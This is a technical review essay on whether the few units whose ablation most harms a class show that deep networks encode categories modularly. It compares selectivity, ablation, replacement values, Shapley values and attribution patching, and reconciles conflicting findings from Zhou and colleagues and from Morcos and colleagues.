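# Whether a few neurons that matter most for a class show that deep networks encode categories in modules

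## The claim, and the argument built on it

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on a scene classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs by the kind of place they show. Switching off the one unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy on the class "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and accuracy over all 365 classes from 50.6% to 50.4%.

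Results like this bear on how deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current systems for images, sound and language, store knowledge. A trained network might hold its knowledge of a category such as "bedroom" in one identifiable part or spread it throughout. Some researchers take selective damage as a sign that networks encode categories in separate parts, which people can understand one at a time. Others reply that the same damage could occur in a network without such parts. The question matters in practice because an engineer who knew which part handles what could repair one fault without changing the rest. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, tried something similar on a classifier that labels faces by gender. When they switched off the units that most lowered its accuracy on a balanced set of faces, its accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

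### Layers, units and ablation

A classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, typically using a million or more labelled images, until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

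Most of the evidence on this question comes from convolutional networks. In their earlier layers, a unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the image and produces an activation at every position, so a filter for beds yields a map with high values where a bed is. Authors use the terms "neuron", "node", "channel" and "filter"; this report uses "unit" for all of them. AlexNet, the network with the bed unit, has eight layers and about 60 million weights, a modest size by later standards. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review of the field, describes early units in such networks as responding to edges, middle ones to textures and the last ones to whole objects. Some units in the middle layers don't fit any meaningful description.

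The final layer has one output for each class. Write $a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ in the layer just below, and $w_{ci}$ for the weight that connects this unit to class $c$. The score of the class is then

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ci}\,a_i ,$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, by dividing $e^{s_c}$ by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The class with the highest number is the network's answer.

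Ablating a unit means switching it off in the trained network and running the test images again. If the unit is directly below the output, each class score loses only the term $w_{ci}a_i$, the unit's activation times its weight for that class. Classes with a large positive weight lose the most, classes with a weight near zero barely change, and classes with a negative weight gain. By this arithmetic alone, ablating one unit can badly hurt a few classes without changing the average. The effect of ablating a unit in an earlier layer passes through the later layers and can't be calculated with such a simple sum, so researchers measure it.

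Ablation procedures differ slightly. Zhou and colleagues set the unit's weights to zero, whereas Ghorbani and Zou fixed its output at its average over a set of images, so that later layers still received a signal of the usual size. Researchers normally leave the remaining weights unchanged, but studies of network compression, cited by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, have found that a network can lose many units and recover its overall accuracy with some retraining. An ablation therefore shows whether one trained network relies on a unit, but not whether the task requires it.

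### Local and distributed codes

A code is local when one unit stands for one thing. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, defined this strictly: a unit is selective for a category if its activations for members of the category never overlap with its activations for anything else. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A distributed code can represent more things with the same number of units. Ten on-off units can represent ten things in a local code, but they can form 1,024 different patterns.

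Losing units also affects the two codes differently. Gale and colleagues consider what happens when a fifth of the units drop out at random. A fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a local code for a given thing is unharmed four times out of five and lost entirely otherwise. The inference is appealing because when one class collapses and the rest still work, as in the bed experiment, the damage looks like what would happen to a local code.

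The dispute began in the study of the brain, before deep learning. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported that certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places, and looking for what each neuron responds to became a standard method. It eventually led to the discovery of "concept cells", which respond to one person or object almost regardless of how it looks. The best known of these responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But the experimenters had shown the patient only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that between 50 and 150 other images would also activate the cell. Psychologists of the parallel distributed processing school held instead that networks learn distributed codes, and according to Gale and colleagues they were so sure of this that few people checked single units. Recordings from the brain have since given the distributed view some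 support. Barrett and colleagues note that neurons with clear preferences turned out to be relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous preferences often carry a good deal of information when researchers analyse them as a population. The question is still open in neuroscience too. Cao (2025) introduces the coding of face identity as a contest between two extreme hypotheses, one of which is a broad distributed code.

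Researchers who study artificial networks took both the question and the methods from neuroscience. In *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) took the brain's category-selective regions as their model, such as the area that responds to faces, and showed networks the kinds of images that brain-imaging studies use to locate those regions. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) reported that "cat neurons", which respond only to images of cats, were no more important to a network's accuracy than units with no clear preference. Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that deleting selective units does damage accuracy on particular classes, which a measure of overall accuracy can miss.

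A code can also fall between local and distributed. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) scored units from 0 to 1 by how far their strongest responses belong to a single class. They placed local codes near the top of the scale and distributed codes near the bottom, with a wide range in between. A class that depends on ten units out of several hundred falls somewhere in that range.

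### What the claim says

The claim is that a small set of units captures attributes, parts and relations between parts, and that these units are crucial for recognising some of the categories. This is more specific than saying that networks have local codes.

An attribute is a property such as a colour or a texture. One of the filters that Ghorbani and Zou found critical for the class "zebra" responds to diagonal stripes, and Rafegas and colleagues describe a unit for red mushrooms. An early version of the idea concerned only attributes. In *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015) found the activations that best predicted attributes in a network trained only on object names. When they ablated the activations for "furry", "black" and "brown", recognition worsened most for classes such as retrievers and gazelles and hardly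 changed for "bathtub" and "chain".

There is similar evidence that units represent parts of objects. Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responds to wheels, and removing it hurt the network's performance most on classes in which wheels are an important part. The essay *Zoom In* describes how connections between units combine wheels and windows into a car, or eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head.

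The argument is weakest on relations between parts. A unit could respond to a car's wheels and windows regardless of whether the wheels are below the windows. Psychologists test whether relations matter by altering a simple figure in two ways, either moving a part while keeping the relations the same or changing a relation. People mistake the altered figure for the original far more often when the relations stay the same. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running such experiments on networks, recounts an earlier result in which two standard convolutional networks treated both alterations as equally similar to the original. Results from two networks may not hold for all of them, but they are a reason to ask for separate evidence when an author moves from claims about parts to claims about relations.

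The last element, the "subset of the categories", makes the claim weaker than saying that each class has its own grandmother cell. The bed unit, for example, helps the network recognize both bedrooms and youth hostels. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) found 22 units in an audio model that the classes "anger" and "happiness" share. Switching these units off lowered accuracy on both emotions, while accuracy on the other emotions changed only a little.

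### The four steps

Getting from such experiments to a conclusion about how networks encode categories takes four steps.

1. Concentration: removing a few units ruins recognition of a class.
2. Specificity: most other classes survive the removal.
3. Interpretability: people can put into words what those units respond to, and the description explains which classes suffer.
4. Modularity: such units form separate groups that work on their own.

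If all four hold, then the network encodes categories modularly and interpretably. Bau and colleagues come close to testing the first three in a single experiment. When they removed the 20 units that matter most for "ski resort", accuracy on that class fell almost to chance, while accuracy over all classes barely changed. The four most important of these units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They conclude that the units break the recognition of a scene into "simpler sub-problems". This phrase suggests modularity but does not imply it, because overlapping units can solve distinct sub-problems.

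Each step needs its own evidence, because the earlier steps could hold in a network where a later one fails.

Suppose a classifier of 100 animals multiplies every class score by the activation of one unit that measures the brightness of the image. If that unit is removed, the network can no longer recognise zebras, and an experimenter who tested only zebras would correctly report concentration. But the network can no longer recognise any other animal either, so there is no specificity. Something similar happens in practice with whole tasks. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) switched off units tied to one task and compared the drop in accuracy on that task with the drop on three control tasks. The target task usually failed first, but in one of the three models, when the target was animal sounds or language identification,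 accuracy on it began to fall at exactly the same point as accuracy on the controls.

Now suppose that three units feed the class "zebra" and no other. One responds to zebras and burgers, another to zebras and houses, and the last to zebras and aeroplanes. Only a zebra activates all three, which gives "zebra" a score of 3, against 2.5 for "horse" on the same picture. Removing any one of these units lowers the zebra score to 2, so the network classifies zebras as horses. It still recognises burgers, houses and aeroplanes because those classes rely on other units. Concentration and specificity both hold, but a list of the images that activate the removed unit would not show that its removal affects the recognition of zebras and not burgers. Interpretability therefore fails, even though each unit can be described in a few words. The "confusing" units of Morcos and Barrett, which are active for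 a seemingly random assortment of images, would fit well into such a network.

A network's units can be interpretable without being modular. Imagine 100 scene classes and 100 units in a ring, where each class depends on two neighbouring units. Snow and mountain make a ski slope, mountain and water make a mountain lake, water and sand make a beach, and so on around the ring. Removing the two units for "ski slope" destroys the network's ability to recognise that class, impairs its recognition of the class on either side, and leaves the other 97 unaffected. We can explain what the units respond to and why those three classes suffer, but we can't divide the units into separate groups, one for each class, because each class shares a unit with the next.

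The ring also shows how easily a test can miss this. Double dissociation, a standard from the study of brain damage, requires that damage to group A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to group B does the reverse. Ski slopes and beaches pass because they share no units, but ski slopes and mountain lakes fail. An experimenter who compared only classes far apart on the ring would therefore find modules in every comparison. Groups can also pass the test without being able to work on their own. If we add the brightness unit from the animal classifier, on which every score depends, the two units for "ski slope" can do nothing by themselves, although removing them does the same damage as before. Overlap between classes has a parallel in real networks. Escorcia and colleagues found that attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", draw on many of the same activations.

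A network can also be modular without having specialised units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that people confuse the claim that individual units are not specialised with the claim that the computation is not modular. Suppose that one task needs a quantity $x$, another needs an unrelated quantity $y$, and a layer has two units with activations $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating either unit damages both tasks. But a later layer can recover $x$ from the sum of the two activations and $y$ from their difference, so removing only the sum disables the first task and spares the second. The network has separate computations, but they lie along combinations of units, so ablating one unit at a time cannot find them.

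## How a unit's importance for a class is measured

Researchers measure a unit's importance for a class in several ways, and in the same network, importance can look concentrated in a few units by one measure and spread across many by another. Class selectivity measures only how a unit responds to images. The other measures estimate how the network's output changes when unit activations change. They differ in how many units they change at once and in what replaces the original activation.

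### Class selectivity

Class selectivity compares a unit's average activation on one class with its average on all the others. For unit $i$ and class $k$ it is

$$\text{selectivity}(i,k)=\frac{\bar a_i^{\,k}-\bar a_i^{\,-k}}{\bar a_i^{\,k}+\bar a_i^{\,-k}} ,$$

where $\bar a_i^{\,k}$ is the mean activation on images of class $k$ and $\bar a_i^{\,-k}$ is the mean on images of every other class. Zhou and colleagues calculate this for each class in turn. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the index from neuroscience and use only the class to which the unit responds most strongly. Their version runs from 0, when a unit's average is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit is active for a single class. They point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their analysis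 with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces the uncertainty about the class.

Selectivity doesn't measure how later layers use a unit's activation, so a highly selective unit can matter less for a class than a barely selective one. Suppose a network gives a typical picture of a zebra a score of 10 for "zebra" and 8 for "horse", and two units just below the output feed only the zebra score. The first has a mean activation of 0.9 on zebras and 0.1 on everything else, so its selectivity is 0.8, but its weight is only 0.5. Ablating it lowers the zebra score by 0.45, and the network still answers "zebra". The second has a mean activation of 5.5 on zebras and 4.5 on everything else, so its selectivity is only 0.1, but its weight is 3. Ablating it lowers the zebra score by 16.5, and the network answers "horse".

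### Removing one unit, removing many and keeping a few

Single-unit ablation measures importance directly, as the full network's accuracy minus its accuracy without the unit. The result depends heavily on whether accuracy is measured on one class or over all classes. If every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for each class. Ablating the bed unit of Zhou and colleagues lowered accuracy by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom", and together these two drops lower the average over 365 classes by $(23+15)/365$, or about 0.1 point. Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points. With few classes, the damage is easier to see in overall accuracy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ablated a unit that mattered mainly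 for one of ten handwritten digits, and overall accuracy fell by 11.6 points.

Class accuracy is a noisy measure. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has only 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues summarise each unit by its largest class accuracy drop, and the largest of 1,000 noisy numbers will usually be bigger than the drop the same ablation would cause on new images. Class accuracy also counts only the images that belong to the class. A network that answered "zebra" to everything would have perfect zebra accuracy, so zebra accuracy does not measure how much a unit helps by stopping the network from calling horses zebras.

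Ablating one unit at a time can also miss units that compensate for each other's removal. Cumulative ablation removes more and more units and tracks how accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues use a greedy version, removing at each step the remaining unit whose loss lowers the class's accuracy most. Other researchers rank the units once and work down the list, or remove them in random order for comparison. Because a greedy search chooses among many units, it can pick ones that happen to matter for the images used in the search. A fair test needs fresh images, so Ghorbani and Zou split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in half and use one half for testing.

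Removing a set of units tests whether the set is necessary for recognising a class. If removal ruins recognition, the trained network depends on something in the set, though perhaps not on every unit in it. To test whether the set is sufficient, an experimenter ablates all the other units and checks whether the network can still recognise the class. This keep-only test has to include images of other classes, because a network that assigns every image to the tested class would otherwise pass.

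The two tests can give very different results for the same layer. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a layer of 500 units, 100 were enough for full accuracy, but the network could still classify until about 250 of the highest-ranked units were removed. In the layer before it, about 70 units were both necessary and sufficient.

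Researchers who study language models run similar tests with pairs of inputs. They insert activations from an altered input into a run on the original (noising), or do the reverse (denoising). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows why the direction matters. If a component needs both of its inputs, noising either one has an effect, but denoising either one alone has none. If either input is enough, the results are reversed. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), a greedy search based on denoising may discard the first of two required inputs and keep only the second. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that researchers often call a set of components "the" mechanism when changing it alters the behaviour, although changing a different set might have had the same effect.

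### What replaces the activation

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. If the unit that averages 5.5 on zebras and 4.5 on everything else had a weight of 1, setting its activation to zero would lower the zebra score from 10 to 4.5, below the 8 for "horse". Setting it to the unit's average over 100 equally common classes, 4.51, would lower the score only to 9.01, so the network would still classify the image as a zebra. The results differ because zero ablation removes the unit's whole output, most of which is the same for every image, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies.

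The choice of images to average over also affects the result, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes for language models. If an experimenter averaged over zebra images alone, they would replace the unit's activation with a typical zebra activation and find that the unit hardly matters for zebras.

Both zero and the mean can be unusual values for a unit. Zero is unusual for a unit whose activation is usually near 5, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such a value can act as a strong signal to later parts of the network. The damage may then come from that signal rather than from the loss of information. Similarly, a unit with an activation of 0 on 95 out of 100 images and 20 on the other five has a mean of 1, a value it never takes.

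For a unit like that, zero is a more typical value than the mean, which may explain why Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The units in those networks replace negative values with zero. In language models, zero ablation tends to do more harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance when they set the others to zero instead of their means, so a study that uses zero ablation may count more components as necessary.

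Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation, replaces the unit's activation on the zebra image with its activation on a different input, such as a picture of a horse. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this as probably the most principled choice because the replacement values occur naturally. The combination of activations may still be unnatural, since one unit has its value for a horse and the rest have their values for a zebra. The choice of the other image also determines what the test can detect. A unit that responds to four-legged animals has a similar activation for horses and zebras, so it would score close to zero even if the network can't tell zebras from buses without it.

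The choice of replacement value does not always change the conclusion. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated units in six language models using counterfactual values and got similar results with means and zeros. Such agreement makes it less likely that the damage is a side effect of one abnormal value.

### Shapley values

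All the tests so far measure a unit's effect in one particular state of the network, either complete or already damaged in some way. The Shapley value averages over all such states. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats lesion experiments as a game of this kind, in which the players are the parts of the system and the winnings are its performance. For a network with a set $N$ of $n$ units, let $V(S)$ be the accuracy on a class when only the units in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

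$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what the unit adds to the set $S$, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$. The formula therefore gives the unit's average contribution when all units join the network one by one in random order. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, state four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

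- Efficiency: the values of all units add up to the performance of the full network, less whatever performance is left when every unit is ablated.
- Null contribution: a unit that never changes performance, whichever other units are intact, has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two units that always make the same difference have the same value.
- Linearity: if a performance score is the sum of two others, a unit's value for it is the sum of its values for the two.

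Shapley values are linear, and overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a unit's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the classes. Shapley values for overall accuracy therefore obscure units that serve a single class, as single ablations do, and finding such units requires calculating values for each class. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to many outputs at once, giving each unit a separate value for every output.

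### A class that depends on (A or B) and C

To see how far the measures can differ, suppose a network recognises a class when unit C is present together with unit A or B. Let $V$ be 1 when the network recognises the class and 0 otherwise.

Removing A or B alone has no effect, because the other can replace it, but removing C destroys recognition. A unit's Shapley value here is the fraction of the six possible orders of adding the units in which its addition makes recognition possible. C does this in ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA, A in CAB, and B in CBA. The values are 4/6 for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

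| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the unit is removed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Performance when only this unit is kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |

Removing A and B together destroys recognition of the class, so C isn't enough by itself. Single ablation misses this because it removes only one unit at a time, and suggests that the class depends on C alone. A greedy search would miss it too, because it would remove C first and stop when accuracy fell to zero.

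The apparent concentration grows with the number of substitutes. If nine interchangeable units replace A and B, C's Shapley value rises to 9/10 and each of the nine gets 1/90. An experimenter might well report that one unit is responsible for the class, although the network can't recognise the class without at least one of the nine. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where each string player has a small value because the others can cover for a missing player, but the string section as a whole has a large value.

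Substitutes can also hide a unit's importance. If the earlier example with A, B and C also has a unit D that can stand in for C, the network needs (A or B) and (C or D). Removing any single unit then has no effect, so C's single-removal score falls from 1 to 0 even though C works as before. All four units have a Shapley value of 1/4. A list of important units therefore depends on the measure and on how many substitutes each unit has, as well as on what each unit does.

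### Estimating Shapley values in large networks

Six orders are easy to check by hand. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) could still exhaustively lesion a small network that plays an arcade game. But Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, and each filter doubles the number of subsets, so they combined three shortcuts. Vahedifar and colleagues adopted the same shortcuts in 2026.

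The first is to draw orders at random and average each unit's contribution over the sample. The second, early truncation, reduces the work within each order. The algorithm starts with the full network and removes units one at a time. Once performance falls below a threshold, it counts the contributions of all the remaining units as zero. This makes the calculation about ten times faster, but it ignores whatever a unit might contribute to a badly damaged network.

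The last shortcut comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler decides which of several slot machines to try next. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the top 100 units, so they did not need an exact value for each one. After every round, the algorithm calculates a confidence interval for each unit's value and keeps sampling only the units that could still fall on either side of the cut-off. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 under plain random sampling, and the two methods produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.988.

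Before listing the critical units for a class, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of units that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the remaining units was bound to do less damage to other classes, so some of the specificity they found comes from this exclusion.

### Redundant and jointly informative units

Amjad and colleagues argue that no score calculated from one unit's activations at a time can give a complete picture, and give three examples. In the first, one class is so easy to recognise that every unit in a layer separates that class from the rest better than it separates any other. A score based on each unit's best class then ranks the units only by how well they pick out this one class, and a network that keeps only the top-ranked units may fail on all the other classes.

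In the second example, two units have identical activations on every image. Each carries a lot of information about the class, so a measure such as mutual information ranks both highly, but either one could be removed if the other's weights were adjusted to compensate.

Two units can carry the same information about a class and both be necessary to the trained network. Suppose that each adds 1 to a class score that must reach 1.5 for the network to recognize the class. Ablating either unit then destroys recognition. If each adds 2 instead, recognition survives the loss of either one. The effect of ablating a unit therefore depends on how much the unit adds to the score, as well as on whether another unit carries the same information.

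The third example is the exclusive or. Two units are each on for half of the images, and the class is present when exactly one of them is on. Each unit alone is on equally often whether or not the class is present, so its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are both zero, and a ranking by selectivity would place it at the bottom. Yet the two units together determine the class completely, and setting either one to zero reduces the network to guessing.

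Amjad and colleagues believe that the networks they trained contain both redundant units and units that are informative only jointly. In one layer of a network trained on pictures of clothing, they ablated the 50 lowest-ranked of 100 units with hardly any loss. They attribute this to redundancy, since most units in the layer were active and informative. They recommend cumulative ablation for this reason. Meyes and colleagues similarly found that ablating two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

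Ranking units from different layers together can also make informative units look less important than uninformative ones. Amjad and colleagues found that units in deeper layers tend to carry more information about the class individually, but are also more redundant. When they ranked all units of a network together, the least informative units came mostly from the first layer, and removing these did more harm than removing units at random. Within a single layer, the more informative units were usually the more important ones.

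### Attribution patching

Ablating every unit separately takes too long in a large language model, which can have hundreds of thousands of units or more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $a_i$ be a unit's activation on the original input, $a_i'$ its activation on an altered input, and $m$ a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two answers. The estimated effect of replacing one activation with the other is

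$$\Delta m_i\approx(a_i'-a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. For each input, the calculation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all units at once. Han and colleagues used this calculation to pick the most important 0.1% of units for each of 46 tasks, then checked these units by ablation.

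The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from $a_i$ to $a_i'$. If a unit has an activation of 3 and a later layer caps its effect at 1, a small change in activation doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero and the unit appears useless, even though setting its activation to zero would remove the whole effect. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient over the path between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct effect, 1. Neither method solves the problem of substitutes, because both estimate the effect of changing one unit while the others stay as they are.

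### How well the measures agree

Measures from the same family often agree closely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared two gradient-based scores in a language model, one relative to zero and one relative to an altered input. Both gave the same ranking of the top 50 units, and 44 of those units were also in the top 50 by integrated gradients.

Measures of different kinds agree much less. *Shannon observables* (2025) compared the damage from ablating single units with five common substitutes, including the size of a unit's weights and its average activation. In tiny classifiers of handwritten digits, with five units in each of three hidden layers, none of the five substitutes correlated significantly with the damage in all three layers. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues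 (2026) compared the size of individual weights with the accuracy lost when they were removed. At most about a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% whose removal hurt accuracy most, compared with the tenth expected by chance. Ghorbani and Zou had already found a large gap between two more elaborate measures. Removing the 20 filters with the highest Shapley values for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 8%, while removing the top 20 by conductance, a gradient-based measure, reduced it to 40%.

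Importance scores can also look concentrated because of the output the experimenter chose to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads, which are larger components than single units, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When he measured only the effect on the final answer, one head out of hundreds accounted for at least 96% of the total importance in two of the four models. The model has usually stated that answer in its reasoning already and only has to copy it. The dominant head was also the most important for the reasoning itself, but the ranking of the other heads was close to arbitrary. In one of these two models, removing heads according to this ranking lowered accuracy by 27.6 points more than removing them according to their effect on the reasoning.

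Mishra also questions whether the importance of single units can be measured in such models. In a model with about 250,000 units, ablating one typically had a smaller effect than rounding error. Importance rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06 for single units, but 0.78 for groups of 100. This is one preprint about reasoning in small language models, and the correlation over all units could be close to zero even if a few of them mattered consistently. Some single units in image classifiers have much larger effects. The bed unit's 23-point effect on "youth hostel" corresponds to 46 of the 200 test images in that class.

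## Experiments that find class importance in a few units

Ablation can test concentration and specificity directly. In 2018, two groups of researchers used it on image classifiers and reached nearly opposite conclusions about selective units.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks generalise, meaning they classify new images well, while others only memorise their training images. They reasoned that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so damage to a random part is more likely to hit something the network uses. To test this, they shuffled some of the training labels, which forced the network to memorise those images, and then ablated more and more units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner. The researchers also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its correct labels,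 and the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

Good networks, then, don't rely heavily on randomly chosen units, but they could still rely on particular ones. If ten units out of several thousand were crucial for recognising zebras, removing units in random order would rarely take out many of those ten early.

Morcos and colleagues next tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used a small network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn and measured how much the test loss changed. The loss is an error score that also depends on how confident the network is in the right answer. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes in loss and the units' class selectivity. A rank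 correlation is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating others. The results were similar when the researchers used mutual information instead of selectivity.

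Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying such units to understand networks may mislead researchers. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not hold for units selective for a feature such as fur. Some units mattered more than others, but class selectivity was a poor way to find them.

A pilot experiment in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) gives a similar result for ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network. It compared ways of choosing which units to prune, or remove to make the network smaller. In all three training runs, scores based on a unit's relation to the labels worked less well than scores based on how replaceable the unit is locally.

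### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablations but recorded accuracy on each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 1.6 million training photographs in 365 scene classes. In the AlexNet trained on Places, ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 percentage points and also reduced accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle".

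In the last convolutional layer of the Places network, ablating a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes inflates the per-class drops somewhat, but a 10-point drop is 20 of a class's 200 test images, and the drop for "waterfall" was 100 images. Ablating a unit also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, which had no recognisable connection with what the unit responds to.

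When Zhou and colleagues used greedy ablation, removing five units lowered accuracy on the targeted class by about 28 points, averaged over all classes. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40 points, from about 50% to roughly 10%. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues appear to have used the same validation images to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy, so the effect might be somewhat smaller on new images.

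Zhou and colleagues tested whether removing any single piece of a layer's activity would hurt some class as much as removing a unit does. They treated the layer's activations as coordinates, with one axis per unit, and rotated the axes at random so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. They then set one coordinate to zero, which removed one random mixture, and rotated the activations back. Without the zeroing, the two rotations would cancel out and change nothing. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random mixture did. The difference in overall accuracy was so small that Zhou and colleagues had to magnify the scale of their graph 1,000 times to make it visible.

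The control shows that the units are special compared with random directions, but not that they are the best directions. A random mixture contains a little of each of hundreds of units, so removing it should cause slight damage in many places. A mixture chosen to match a class could still matter more than any single unit, as in the example of the two tasks that depend on the sum and the difference of two activations.

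### The effect of the training method

Two common training techniques, batch normalisation and dropout, reduce how much class accuracy depends on single units. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard average and spread. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network can't depend on any one unit being present.

When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit caused a smaller drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. Applying dropout to half of the units in the last convolutional layer had a stronger effect. It lowered overall accuracy by 2% and greatly reduced this drop for every unit in that layer, but the drops became larger in the layer before it. Dropout therefore moved some of the dependence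 to another layer, and examining only the last convolutional layer would have overestimated how far dropout had spread the information.

Morcos and colleagues obtained compatible results by ablating units at random. Networks with batch normalisation withstood this better, and their units were less class-selective but carried more information about the classes. Dropout protected networks only up to about the fraction of units switched off at a time in training, such as 20%. Beyond that, networks trained on shuffled labels failed quickly. They explain that a network can withstand dropout by copying information into just enough units to keep working when that fraction is removed.

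A network trained with heavy dropout can still depend on a small number of filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to label faces by gender. One version was trained with dropout that switched off half of its filters at each step, and it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 98% for the other. The dropout version was more robust to the removal of important filters, but removing the 30 most important still destroyed its performance. The task had only two classes, so the experiment is evidence that importance is concentrated in a few filters, but it doesn't show whether such filters are specific to one class among many.

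### Why the two findings are compatible

Suppose a network has ten equally common classes. Ablating unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points and leaves the others unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 3 points. Ablating unit B lowers accuracy on every class, and therefore overall, by 5 points. B matters more for overall accuracy, but the largest drop in any one class is six times as big for A. If selective units tend to be like A and unselective ones like B, ablating the more selective units will do more damage to a single class but less damage overall.

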